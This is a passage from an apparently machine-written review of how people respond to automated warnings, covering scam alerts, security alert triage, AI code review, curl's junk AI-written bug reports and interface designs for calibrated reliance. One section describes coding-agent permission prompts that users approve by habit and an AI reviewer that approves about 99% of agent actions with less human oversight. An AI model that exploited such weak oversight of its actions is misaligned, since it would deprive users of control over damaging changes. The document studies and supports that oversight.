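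### Warnings during a conversation

Many scammers do not ask for money in their first message and may spend weeks building a friendship or romance before they do. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes an AI system that follows the whole conversation and warns the user when it starts to look like a scam. In a test with 45 people, the system produced 270 warnings. The reported percentages imply these counts.

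| View of the warning | Warnings | Chose to continue the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 179 | 13 |
| Partly agreed | 58 | 0 |
| Disagreed | 33 | 7 |

People rejected 12% of the warnings outright. Some of those rejections may have been right, since in a separate test the system wrongly flagged five of 76 harmless conversations written to resemble scams.

People who disagreed with the warning were more likely to continue, but most of those who continued had agreed with it. Convincing everyone that the warnings were right would therefore not have stopped all the risky choices. In the sequence from the first section, acting on a warning comes after believing it, and these people did not take that later step. They were not risking their own money, so the test can't show how often this would happen to someone who had grown attached to the scammer.

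An early warning can also seem wrong because the evidence has not yet appeared. When people correctly identified a scam, they did so later than the system 69% of the time. A warning after five friendly messages gives someone more time to escape than one after 50, but less reason to believe it.

Scammers can argue against a warning. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a caller who pretends to be a prosecutor and answers a scam alert with forged court documents. They played 98 people a scripted call of this kind and measured their suspicion at five stages. One group got no AI help, and another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. At every stage, a third group saw the AI's prediction of what the caller would say next.

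By the end of the call, average suspicion was 4.4 without AI, 5.6 with the single warning and 5.7 with the predictions. The small difference between the last two gives little reason to think repeated predictions work better than one well-timed warning. The participants knew from the start that the call might be a scam, and the researchers measured suspicion, not whether people would hang up.

People's opinions of such help are a poor guide to whether it protects them. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), young people fell for job scams more easily and rated AI assistance as less helpful, but those who received it identified scams more accurately than young people who did not. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 865 people used tools that detect phishing websites. Calibrated trust predicted how much people relied on the tools, and those who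 relied on them more avoided more phishing sites.

### How an operations centre sorts alerts

A security operations centre collects alerts from antivirus programs, network monitors and other tools. Analysts start with triage, a quick check of whether an alert points to a real attack. They look at which computer and user were involved and what else happened around that time. They then close the alert or pass it to a more experienced colleague, who investigates further and may disconnect a machine or lock an account.

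Security analysts often receive more alerts than they can check. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, but five analysts working eight-hour shifts have 40 hours, enough for 240 alerts. If they choose alerts at random, an alert about a real attack has a 24% chance of being checked that day.

There are few independent measurements of how many alerts go uninvestigated. Many of the figures come from companies that sell software for handling alerts and have an interest in making the problem look large. Researchers have more often studied false positives, which published estimates put at 50–90% of the alerts analysts face.

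For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, which they had to check by hand. But they attributed most of these to what the researchers call benign triggers, events that the tool detects correctly but that have an innocent explanation. For example, a tool may report that someone copied thousands of files at midnight, when that person was an administrator making a backup.

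If a security tool detects files being copied during a scheduled backup, its alert is correct if it reports only the copying but wrong if it calls the copying an attack. Detecting file copying more accurately would not help, because the analyst needs to know about the backup. An AI system has the same difficulty if it can't see the company's maintenance schedule.

Researchers disagree about how much false positives matter. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed operations centre staff for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and argued that false positives did not significantly affect the centres' work. They also found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was going wrong. These interviews and those by Alahmadi and colleagues took place before language models were common in such work, and they record staff opinions without measuring how many attacks staff missed.

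*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a small field study in which 12 employees of an operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. They weren't necessarily guessing, since experienced people often recognise patterns they can't put into words. But poor justifications make wrong dismissals hard to catch, because a colleague can't tell from the analyst's reasons whether a decision was sound.

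### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers reportedly got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put one program on the tills to copy card details and another on Target's servers to send them out.

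| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install the program for sending out data, and FireEye security software raises urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update the program, FireEye raises more alerts, and stolen data starts to leave |
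| 12 December | The Justice Department contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malicious software |

The first FireEye alerts came about two days before any card details left the network. The alerts went to Target's security staff, who did not respond. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had not allowed it to. FireEye had also identified the outside servers where the thieves were sending the data. Target's managers testified that they did not know about the breach until the Justice Department contacted them.

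It is less clear why the security team did nothing. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which did not indicate that card details were at risk. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that the team could have mistaken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. They do not establish how many other alerts the team received that week, or whether anyone read the malware alerts and decided not to act. Without that information, we can't tell from this case whether the team was careless, overloaded or reasonably sceptical.

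The staff report does not describe FireEye's software as AI, but an AI alert could fail in the same way. A language model could replace "malware.binary" with a sentence explaining that a new program was sending data out of the company. That would help an analyst who opened the alert and did not understand it, but would not help if nobody opened the alert.

### AI that sorts the queue

AI can also do the triage itself. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products, which judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups, each of which judged 25 emails. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. The third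 got the emails in the same order but didn't know AI was involved.

The AI had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails that Bono used, so he introduced errors by swapping its verdicts. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the AI had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without AI.

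| Email and verdict | Called malicious with AI | Called malicious without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

Analysts with AI rejected 12% of its correct warnings. They knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right, and they earned four points for recognising a malicious email but only one for recognising a harmless one. Under the threshold rule from the third section, they would score more on average by calling an email malicious whenever the chance that it was malicious was above 20%. Bono presents the analysts' independence as a sign that they did not simply approve the AI's verdicts, but accepting every warning would have earned them 16 points on the five flagged emails, compared with the roughly 14.5 they earned on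 average.

The same analysts who under-relied on the AI's warnings trusted it too much when it cleared an email. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI.

Longer explanations might help analysts spot the AI's mistakes, but they would also take time to read. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) argues that analysts working under time pressure need explanations that are quick to absorb and relevant to the case.

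### Alerts that nobody sees

Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. Bono supports this arrangement because analysts tended to agree with the AI about those emails anyway. He calculated that analysts working this way found between three and 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI, depending on how accurate the AI was and how many emails were malicious. At both ends of that range, about 83% of the gain came from putting the flagged emails first and hiding the others, and the rest came from the AI's verdicts and explanations.

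The arrangement also changes how malicious emails get through. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the AI flags 80% of the malicious ones.

| What happens to the 120 malicious emails | Number |
|---|---|
| The AI flags them and the analyst agrees | 84 |
| The AI flags them and the analyst disagrees | 12 |
| The AI closes them and no analyst sees them | 24 |

Analysts without AI caught 79% of malicious emails, which would be about 95 of the 120, compared with 84 for analysts with AI. That difference could be due to chance. Malicious emails escape twice as often because the AI hid them as because an analyst rejected its warning. Training analysts to trust the warnings could recover at most 12 emails. If the AI flagged every malicious email, as it did on the original 93, analysts would catch about 106. At the trial's rates, the AI must flag about 90% of malicious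 emails for analysts to catch as many as they would without it.

This comparison assumes that analysts without AI would check all 1,000 emails. In a centre that can check only a quarter of its queue, an AI system that hides 24 malicious emails could still prevent many more from being missed. The time it saves is useful only if analysts spend it on other alerts or closer investigation.

If analysts review only the emails that the AI flags, they will record its false alarms but none of its misses, so it will look safer than it is. A centre can check for misses by reviewing a random sample of the emails that the AI has closed. In the example, the AI closes 880 emails, including the 24 malicious ones, so a sample of 100 has about a 94% chance of including at least one malicious email. The reviewers should not know that the AI closed these emails, since analysts in Bono's trial missed far more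 of its mistakes when they knew what it had decided.

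## Correct findings about code that programmers reject

Programmers also get automatic warnings about mistakes in their code. These differ from sepsis or phishing alerts because a programmer can agree that a warning is correct and still have a good reason not to change the code.

### Static analysis

Static-analysis tools look for likely mistakes in a program without running it, mostly by following fixed rules. Programmers were ignoring their warnings long before AI reviewers existed. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought the tools were useful, but false positives and the way the tools presented warnings put them off.

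Developers also left true warnings unfixed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them but fixed only 640. Many of the others were real bugs that did not matter enough to fix. The code was already in use, and changing it would have taken time and might have introduced new mistakes.

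Facebook's engineers found that the timing of warnings mattered a great deal. They first ran their analysis tool, Infer, overnight and gave developers lists of 20 to 30 problems, and developers fixed almost none. When the tool instead commented on each change as its author submitted it for review, developers fixed over 70% of the problems. The tool was no more accurate, but an author who is still working on a change remembers how the code works and can fix a problem in minutes, whereas a developer with a list of old problems has to stop other work and relearn the code.

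Google also moved its warnings into code review and limited which ones developers saw. According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check must be understandable, easy to act on and potentially important, and must produce fewer than 10% "effective false positives". Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and the team responsible then improves or removes unhelpful checks. Sadowski and colleagues report that engineers choose to fix thousands of the remaining issues every day before the code goes into use.

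A warning is an effective false positive if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. This is a sensible way to decide which warnings to show, but it can't measure under-reliance because it counts a developer's mistaken dismissal as a fault in the tool. It could also lead Google to drop a check that finds a few serious bugs if developers ignore 15% of its warnings.

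### How often developers act on AI comments

Developers usually propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues review before accepting. AI systems now review pull requests too, and comment on anything from security holes to variable names.

Published acceptance rates for AI code review comments range from under 1% to 84%, partly because researchers count different things. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether later code changes addressed each comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted comments whose discussion threads someone had marked as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) judged acceptance from developers' written replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer.

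Other figures come from companies' own tools. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites an estimate from the appliance maker Beko. The software company ZenML gives OpenAI's internal figure, and *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports a one-week trial of a tool that looks for security problems.

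| Study or company | What counted as acting on a comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 16 tools | A later change dealt with it | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool |
| Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted it | 36.4% |
| Google, AutoCommenter | Estimated to be resolved | About 40% |
| OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues, Codex | Thread marked as resolved | 54.8% |
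| Cynthia and colleagues, Cursor | Thread marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues, Copilot | Thread marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Beko | Comment resolved | 73.8% |
| iCodeReviewer, one production line | Developers accepted it | 71% (Java), 84% (C/C++) |

Sun and colleagues found that developers dealt with 60% of human reviewers' comments, a far higher share than for any of the AI tools. But 88% of the AI comments they collected came from a single tool, which reviewed a whole file at a time and attached its comment to the end, so developers had to work out which lines the comment referred to. The tools also used models that are now old.

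The quality of the tool seems to matter. On the production line in the table, iCodeReviewer replaced an older tool whose acceptance rates were about 39% for Java and 49% for C/C++. However, the trial lasted only a week, and acceptance stayed low on a second production line.

A review thread can be marked as resolved even if nobody fixed the problem. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less, but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer reformats the code, and the review software marks the comment as outdated even though the function behaves as before. The programmer then blocks negative numbers but forgets zero. A later change blocks both, and another lets zero through again. The thread could stay marked as resolved through all of these changes.

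Alenezi tested how badly such shortcuts can fail on artificial histories of small programs. One rule treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed. When the problem was still there, the rule wrongly marked the comment as resolved 73% of the time. Real projects may differ, but this is why a high resolution rate is weak evidence that developers acted on correct warnings.

### Wrong, unwanted and correct comments

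A programmer who doesn't accept a comment is under-relying on the AI only if the comment was right and the programmer should have acted on it. Lin and colleagues come closest to separating these cases from justified rejections. They collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply and used a language model to sort the replies. On a sample, the model's labels agreed substantially with those of human coders.

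| Developer's reply | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 11,297 | 36% |
| Asked a colleague about it | 2,276 | 7% |
| Said that there was no such problem | 7,570 | 24% |
| Said that the weakness was deliberate | 4,141 | 13% |
| Preferred to write it another way | 3,204 | 10% |
| Said that it was outside the purpose of the change | 1,763 | 6% |
| Said that someone had already dealt with it | 822 | 3% |

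Lin and colleagues count the deliberate weaknesses and personal preferences as valid comments that developers did not want. Together with the accepted comments, that makes 18,642 valid comments, of which developers rejected 39%. Some of those rejections were not under-reliance, because the developer had little to gain from the change. In one, CodeRabbit correctly flagged a function that did not handle errors, and the developer replied that the code was only a prototype. In another, it suggested shortening some tests that the developer already found readable.

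Mistaken rejections are more likely to be among the 7,570 comments that developers called false. In one, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep requesting data forever, and labelled the problem critical. The developer replied that the server decides when to stop. The developer may well be right, but the researchers sorted comments by the developer's explanation and did not test the code. If developers were wrong in one in 20 of these replies, the results would count about 380 correct comments as the AI's mistakes.

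Some of the comments unrelated to the purpose of a change were probably correct too. A developer renaming a button has good reason not to fix an unrelated security hole in the same pull request. Rejecting the comment becomes a problem if nobody opens another pull request to fix the hole.

As CodeRabbit improved between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of its comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. The share of rejected comments that were right about the code also rose, by about 0.3 points a month, so developers' reasons for rejecting comments came to matter more.

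All these figures exclude comments that developers didn't answer. CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in the projects studied, and developers replied to 9% of them. They may have acted on many of the others without replying, or never read them.

Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments from other AI reviewers that were still marked as unresolved, and found a similar mixture. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. In 112, the developer said the code was meant to work that way, and in 67, the developer said the AI was wrong. Developers dismissed only 11 comments as low-value.

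The clearest cases of developers not acting on correct comments were 25 comments that they agreed were useful but postponed. They promised to address four of these in a later pull request and left the other 21 until some later time. Such a delay does little harm when the comment suggests a clearer error message, but a delayed security fix leaves the flaw open to attackers.

Experienced contributors defended the existing design in 81 of 284 discussions (29%), compared with 31 of 186 (17%) for less active contributors. Experienced contributors probably know more about why the code looks as it does. But Yaniv's experiments with historical dates found that people who know more also give less weight to correct advice, and these discussions don't show whether knowledge or overconfidence explains the difference. Researchers could learn more by checking whether rejected comments described bugs that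 someone later had to fix.

### Trust and AI literacy

In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% said they trusted it. In a more recent survey on code review, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. Other common complaints were that comments were too long or complex (53%) and that there were too many (39%).

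About a third (32%) blamed incorrect comments on the AI's lack of information that the team knew but had not written down. This fits the many replies in which developers said that a weakness was deliberate. Unlike incorrect comments, incomplete ones give a programmer no reason to doubt the bugs that a reviewer does find, though a programmer whose reviewer misses half the bugs has reason to keep looking.

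Developers inside an AI company seem more positive. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that 80% of reactions to OpenAI's AI reviewer were positive, but also warns that developers may now rely on it too much.

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues tested 542 American programmers to see whether knowing more about AI helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them more sceptical. According to the protocol for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, participants did three tasks. In each, they wrote some Python code, saw GitHub Copilot's code for the same task and could then revise their own. In the second task, one group saw code that referred to columns that did not exist in the data file, because Copilot could not see the file and had guessed the most likely names. The other group saw working code, and both groups saw working code in the first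 and third tasks.

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, report that people with higher AI literacy took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". They were more selective than other participants, but they also used less of the good advice. In the terms of the second section, they had both better discrimination and a higher threshold.

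The harm from this is harder to judge, because the researchers measured how much weight participants gave the advice by how far their code moved towards Copilot's. Two programs can look different and both work, so a participant whose code was already correct lost nothing by keeping it.

### False reports and real vulnerabilities

Strangers also send programmers warnings, and AI has made these very easy to write. In 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities. In *The I in LLM Stands for Intelligence* (2024), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that people were sending chatbot-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Because the reports were fluent and detailed, they took longer to dismiss than obvious nonsense.

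In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people from a security team of seven, sometimes for hours. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the team works 60 hours for each real vulnerability. At the rate of 15% or more that Stenberg remembered from earlier years, the team would have worked 20 hours or less.

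The curl team began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI, and warned that those who had should expect questions. In January 2026 it stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. The team was responding to a fall in the quality of reports, but these changes also burdened anyone who had used AI to find a real problem.

Stenberg, one of the best-known critics of AI-written reports, nevertheless welcomed correct AI-assisted findings when they came from someone who understood them. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a long list of possible problems that he had found with AI tools. Stenberg wrote in *A New Breed of Analyzers* (2025) that the list had led to about 50 bug fixes. Most of the bugs were minor, but the team had missed them despite years of testing with other tools.

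Nobody knows how many correct reports maintainers have rejected along with the false ones, because a wrongly dismissed vulnerability becomes known only if someone else reports it or an attacker exploits it.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, show how valuable one correct report can be. Security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers took the reports seriously and released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of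 mass attacks.

If only one report in 1,000 described a flaw this serious, and each report took three hours to check, finding it would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. That is little compared with the damage from break-ins at even a small share of the affected websites. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, would have to do this work, while the websites' owners and users would suffer the damage.

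### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write code, run commands and change files on a programmer's computer. Many ask permission before doing something that could cause damage. The request works as a warning because it gives the programmer a chance to prevent a mistake.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this does not prove that users were careless. To find out whether people read the prompts, a developer would need to know how many of the dangerous requests they refused.

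Approval could become automatic. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. A programmer who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time and will go ten days, on average, between mistakes, so they have little reason to look more closely. The dangerous request also looks much like the harmless ones, so habituation makes it easy to miss, as it does with browser warnings.

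Reading every request could still be worthwhile. At ten seconds each, it would take about 17 minutes a day, or a little under three hours for each dangerous command. A lost database can easily take longer than that to rebuild. But the programmer is using the agent to save time, and would have to spend the 17 minutes every day.

Once people approve by habit, the prompt no longer protects them, although the record still shows that they agreed to each action. Some users remove the prompts altogether. According to OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), users of the company's agent, Codex, previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access with much less oversight.

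OpenAI's alternative is to have a second AI agent judge the requests. OpenAI reports that Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often. With fewer requests, programmers have more time to read each one. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests, and when it refuses one, Codex often finds a safer way to continue. The agent catches many, but not all, of the actions that people would want to stop, and the programmer gets no warning when it approves a dangerous one.

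## Changing displays, explanations and training

When a person makes the final decision, designers can still change what that person sees, when they see it and what they learn beforehand. Such a change should lead people to accept more correct output without accepting more wrong output, or to reject more wrong output without rejecting more correct output. Many experiments measure only one of these errors, so a display that makes people reject everything can appear to fix over-reliance.

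### Letting people adjust the output

People use an algorithm more readily if they can alter its answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports three experiments that tested this. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for closer predictions. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could make limited changes.

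| What people could do to the forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing | 32% |
| Experiment 1: replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Experiment 1: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Experiment 2: nothing | 47% |
| Experiment 2: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Experiment 2: adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Experiment 2: adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

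People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. Those who could move a forecast by two percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average. In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them used the model. In the third experiment, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts had a higher opinion of it and were more likely to choose an algorithm again, even after learning how well they had done.

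The method gets people to accept a whole set of forecasts, good and bad together. This helps when the algorithm is better than the person, and a tight limit on adjustments keeps the damage small, since someone who can move a forecast by two percentiles can add at most two percentiles to its error. The experiments measured how often people used the model and how accurate they were, not how often they accepted right and wrong output, so they can't show whether people adjusted the forecasts that most needed it. Earlier research cited by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. The method doesn't suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refer a child to hospital.

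In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined the results of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who received one of these treatments was more favourable to algorithms than about 59% of people who did not. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 71%. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of presenting the task as more objective.

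Neither approach gives people information about the particular recommendation they are considering. A doctor who hears that most colleagues like the software has the same reason to accept its next answer whether that answer is right or wrong. The meta-analysis measured aversion, and less aversion leads to better decisions only if the algorithm is usually right when its answer differs from the person's.

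### Explanations

An explanation could help people tell good advice from bad, because a weak reason may expose a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each had a chance to correct the other. About 1,600 people recruited online judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

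On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and 88% when highlights for the AI's answer were added. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

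The law school explanations show why this can happen. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length. A participant who couldn't already see why an option was wrong was unlikely to learn this from an argument in its favour. A chatbot that argues fluently for a wrong answer creates the same problem.

The book reviews were an exception, as highlights there improved accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less. Highlighting the evidence for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task.

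Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. The example-based explanations discussed in the second section also led people to accept more suggestions of both kinds.

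### Confidence scores and worded uncertainty

A confidence score helps people choose which advice to accept if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who accepted the more confident answers and carefully read only those 25 reviews could have caught nearly all the mistakes. The researchers first had to correct the scores using a separate set of reviews, because the original scores were a poor guide to the AI's accuracy.

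Everyone who saw the AI's answers also saw the scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped. The researchers also tried explaining both answers when the AI's confidence was low and only the AI's answer when it was high. People then agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so people who doubted it more also had to work out which seven answers to overrule.

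Another option is to hide the AI's advice when its confidence is low. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, the AI's estimates helped radiologists when its confidence was high and hindered them when it was low. A hospital that showed only the high-confidence estimates might get most of the benefit, as long as radiologists did not take a missing estimate to mean the image was normal.

Chatbots can express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. The result covers only wrong answers, and the effect on correct ones depends on when the chatbot hedges.

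Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. It hedges on 20 of the 100, and people reject half of those. If 14 of the hedged answers are wrong, people reject seven wrong answers and three correct ones. If the chatbot hedges at random, only about four of the hedged answers are wrong, so people reject about two wrong answers and eight correct ones.

### Making people think first

Some designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think about a case before they accept advice on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or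 clicking a button.

| Measure | Advice straight away | Advice with a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps reduced acceptance of wrong advice but did not make people significantly more accurate overall. The researchers did not report how often people rejected correct advice, but the table allows a rough estimate. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. To reach 56% accuracy overall, people who saw the advice straight away must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of the questions the AI got right, compared with about 67% for people with a forcing step. Rejection of correct advice therefore rose from about 28% to about 33%.

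By this estimate, people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. They gained little overall because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so a small loss on correct advice offset a larger gain on wrong advice. The five-point difference in rejection of correct advice is uncertain because it comes from rounded and adjusted averages.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly in their effects, so the experiment is not evidence that making people answer first works better than the other two. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw the analysis first. People also rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex than those that showed advice immediately.

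### Practice with immediate feedback

Feedback can teach people when to rely on an AI system, but it can also make them overreact to its latest mistake. In Shaw and Nave's logic-puzzle experiments, people rejected more wrong advice when they got immediate feedback and a small bonus, but that result doesn't show how they treated correct advice. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen a language model make two mistakes accepted its last answer much less often, although that answer was right about half the time.

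In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) followed this effect from case to case. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. In each case, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, answered again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

When doctors trusted the AI more, they rejected fewer of its correct diagnoses but accepted more of its wrong ones. They rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times, and accepted 26% of the wrong ones when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

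The doctors had little reason to change their minds so much. The software randomly made each answer right or wrong, with a probability tied to the AI's confidence score, so a mistake on one patient was almost no guide to the next. Feedback would be more useful if the mistakes had a pattern people could learn, such as poor results on images from one type of scanner.

A summary of past performance may not be enough either. The radiologists who reviewed their own accuracy and the AI's between two rounds of prostate scans did not significantly improve. Penda's coaching also included personal feedback, but its main measure was the number of unresolved alerts, which could not show whether clinicians had started to accept more wrong alerts.

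### Explanations matched to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to correct for low and high trust as it arose. When a person rated their trust at four or below, the AI added a short explanation supporting its next answer. When the rating was nine or ten, the AI gave one or two reasons why its next answer might be wrong. In their last experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of a simulated AI. Half received explanations matched to their trust. The table covers cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

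| Measure | No added explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56% | 42% |
| Sum of the two error rates, low or high trust | 84% | 68% |
| Final answers correct, low or high trust | 58% | 68% |

The fall in the sum is the most important result, because it means the explanations did more than exchange one error for the other. However, the groups were small, and the explanations may also have changed how often people reported low or high trust. If so, the table compares somewhat different sets of people and questions.

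Explanations worked less well when people saw them with every case. In one version of the science task, always showing supporting explanations made people with low trust reject correct advice more often. It also lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing any.

Making people wait ten seconds before they gave a final answer reduced over-reliance when their trust in the AI was high. But displaying "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

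A working system would have trouble copying this design. Clinicians are unlikely to rate their trust after every patient, and they may not learn the right diagnosis for weeks, if ever. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's past answers and the AI's record, but their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. High trust is also sometimes justified. If the AI is far more accurate than its user, giving the user reasons to doubt it could do more harm than good.

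### Telling people what to do or where to look

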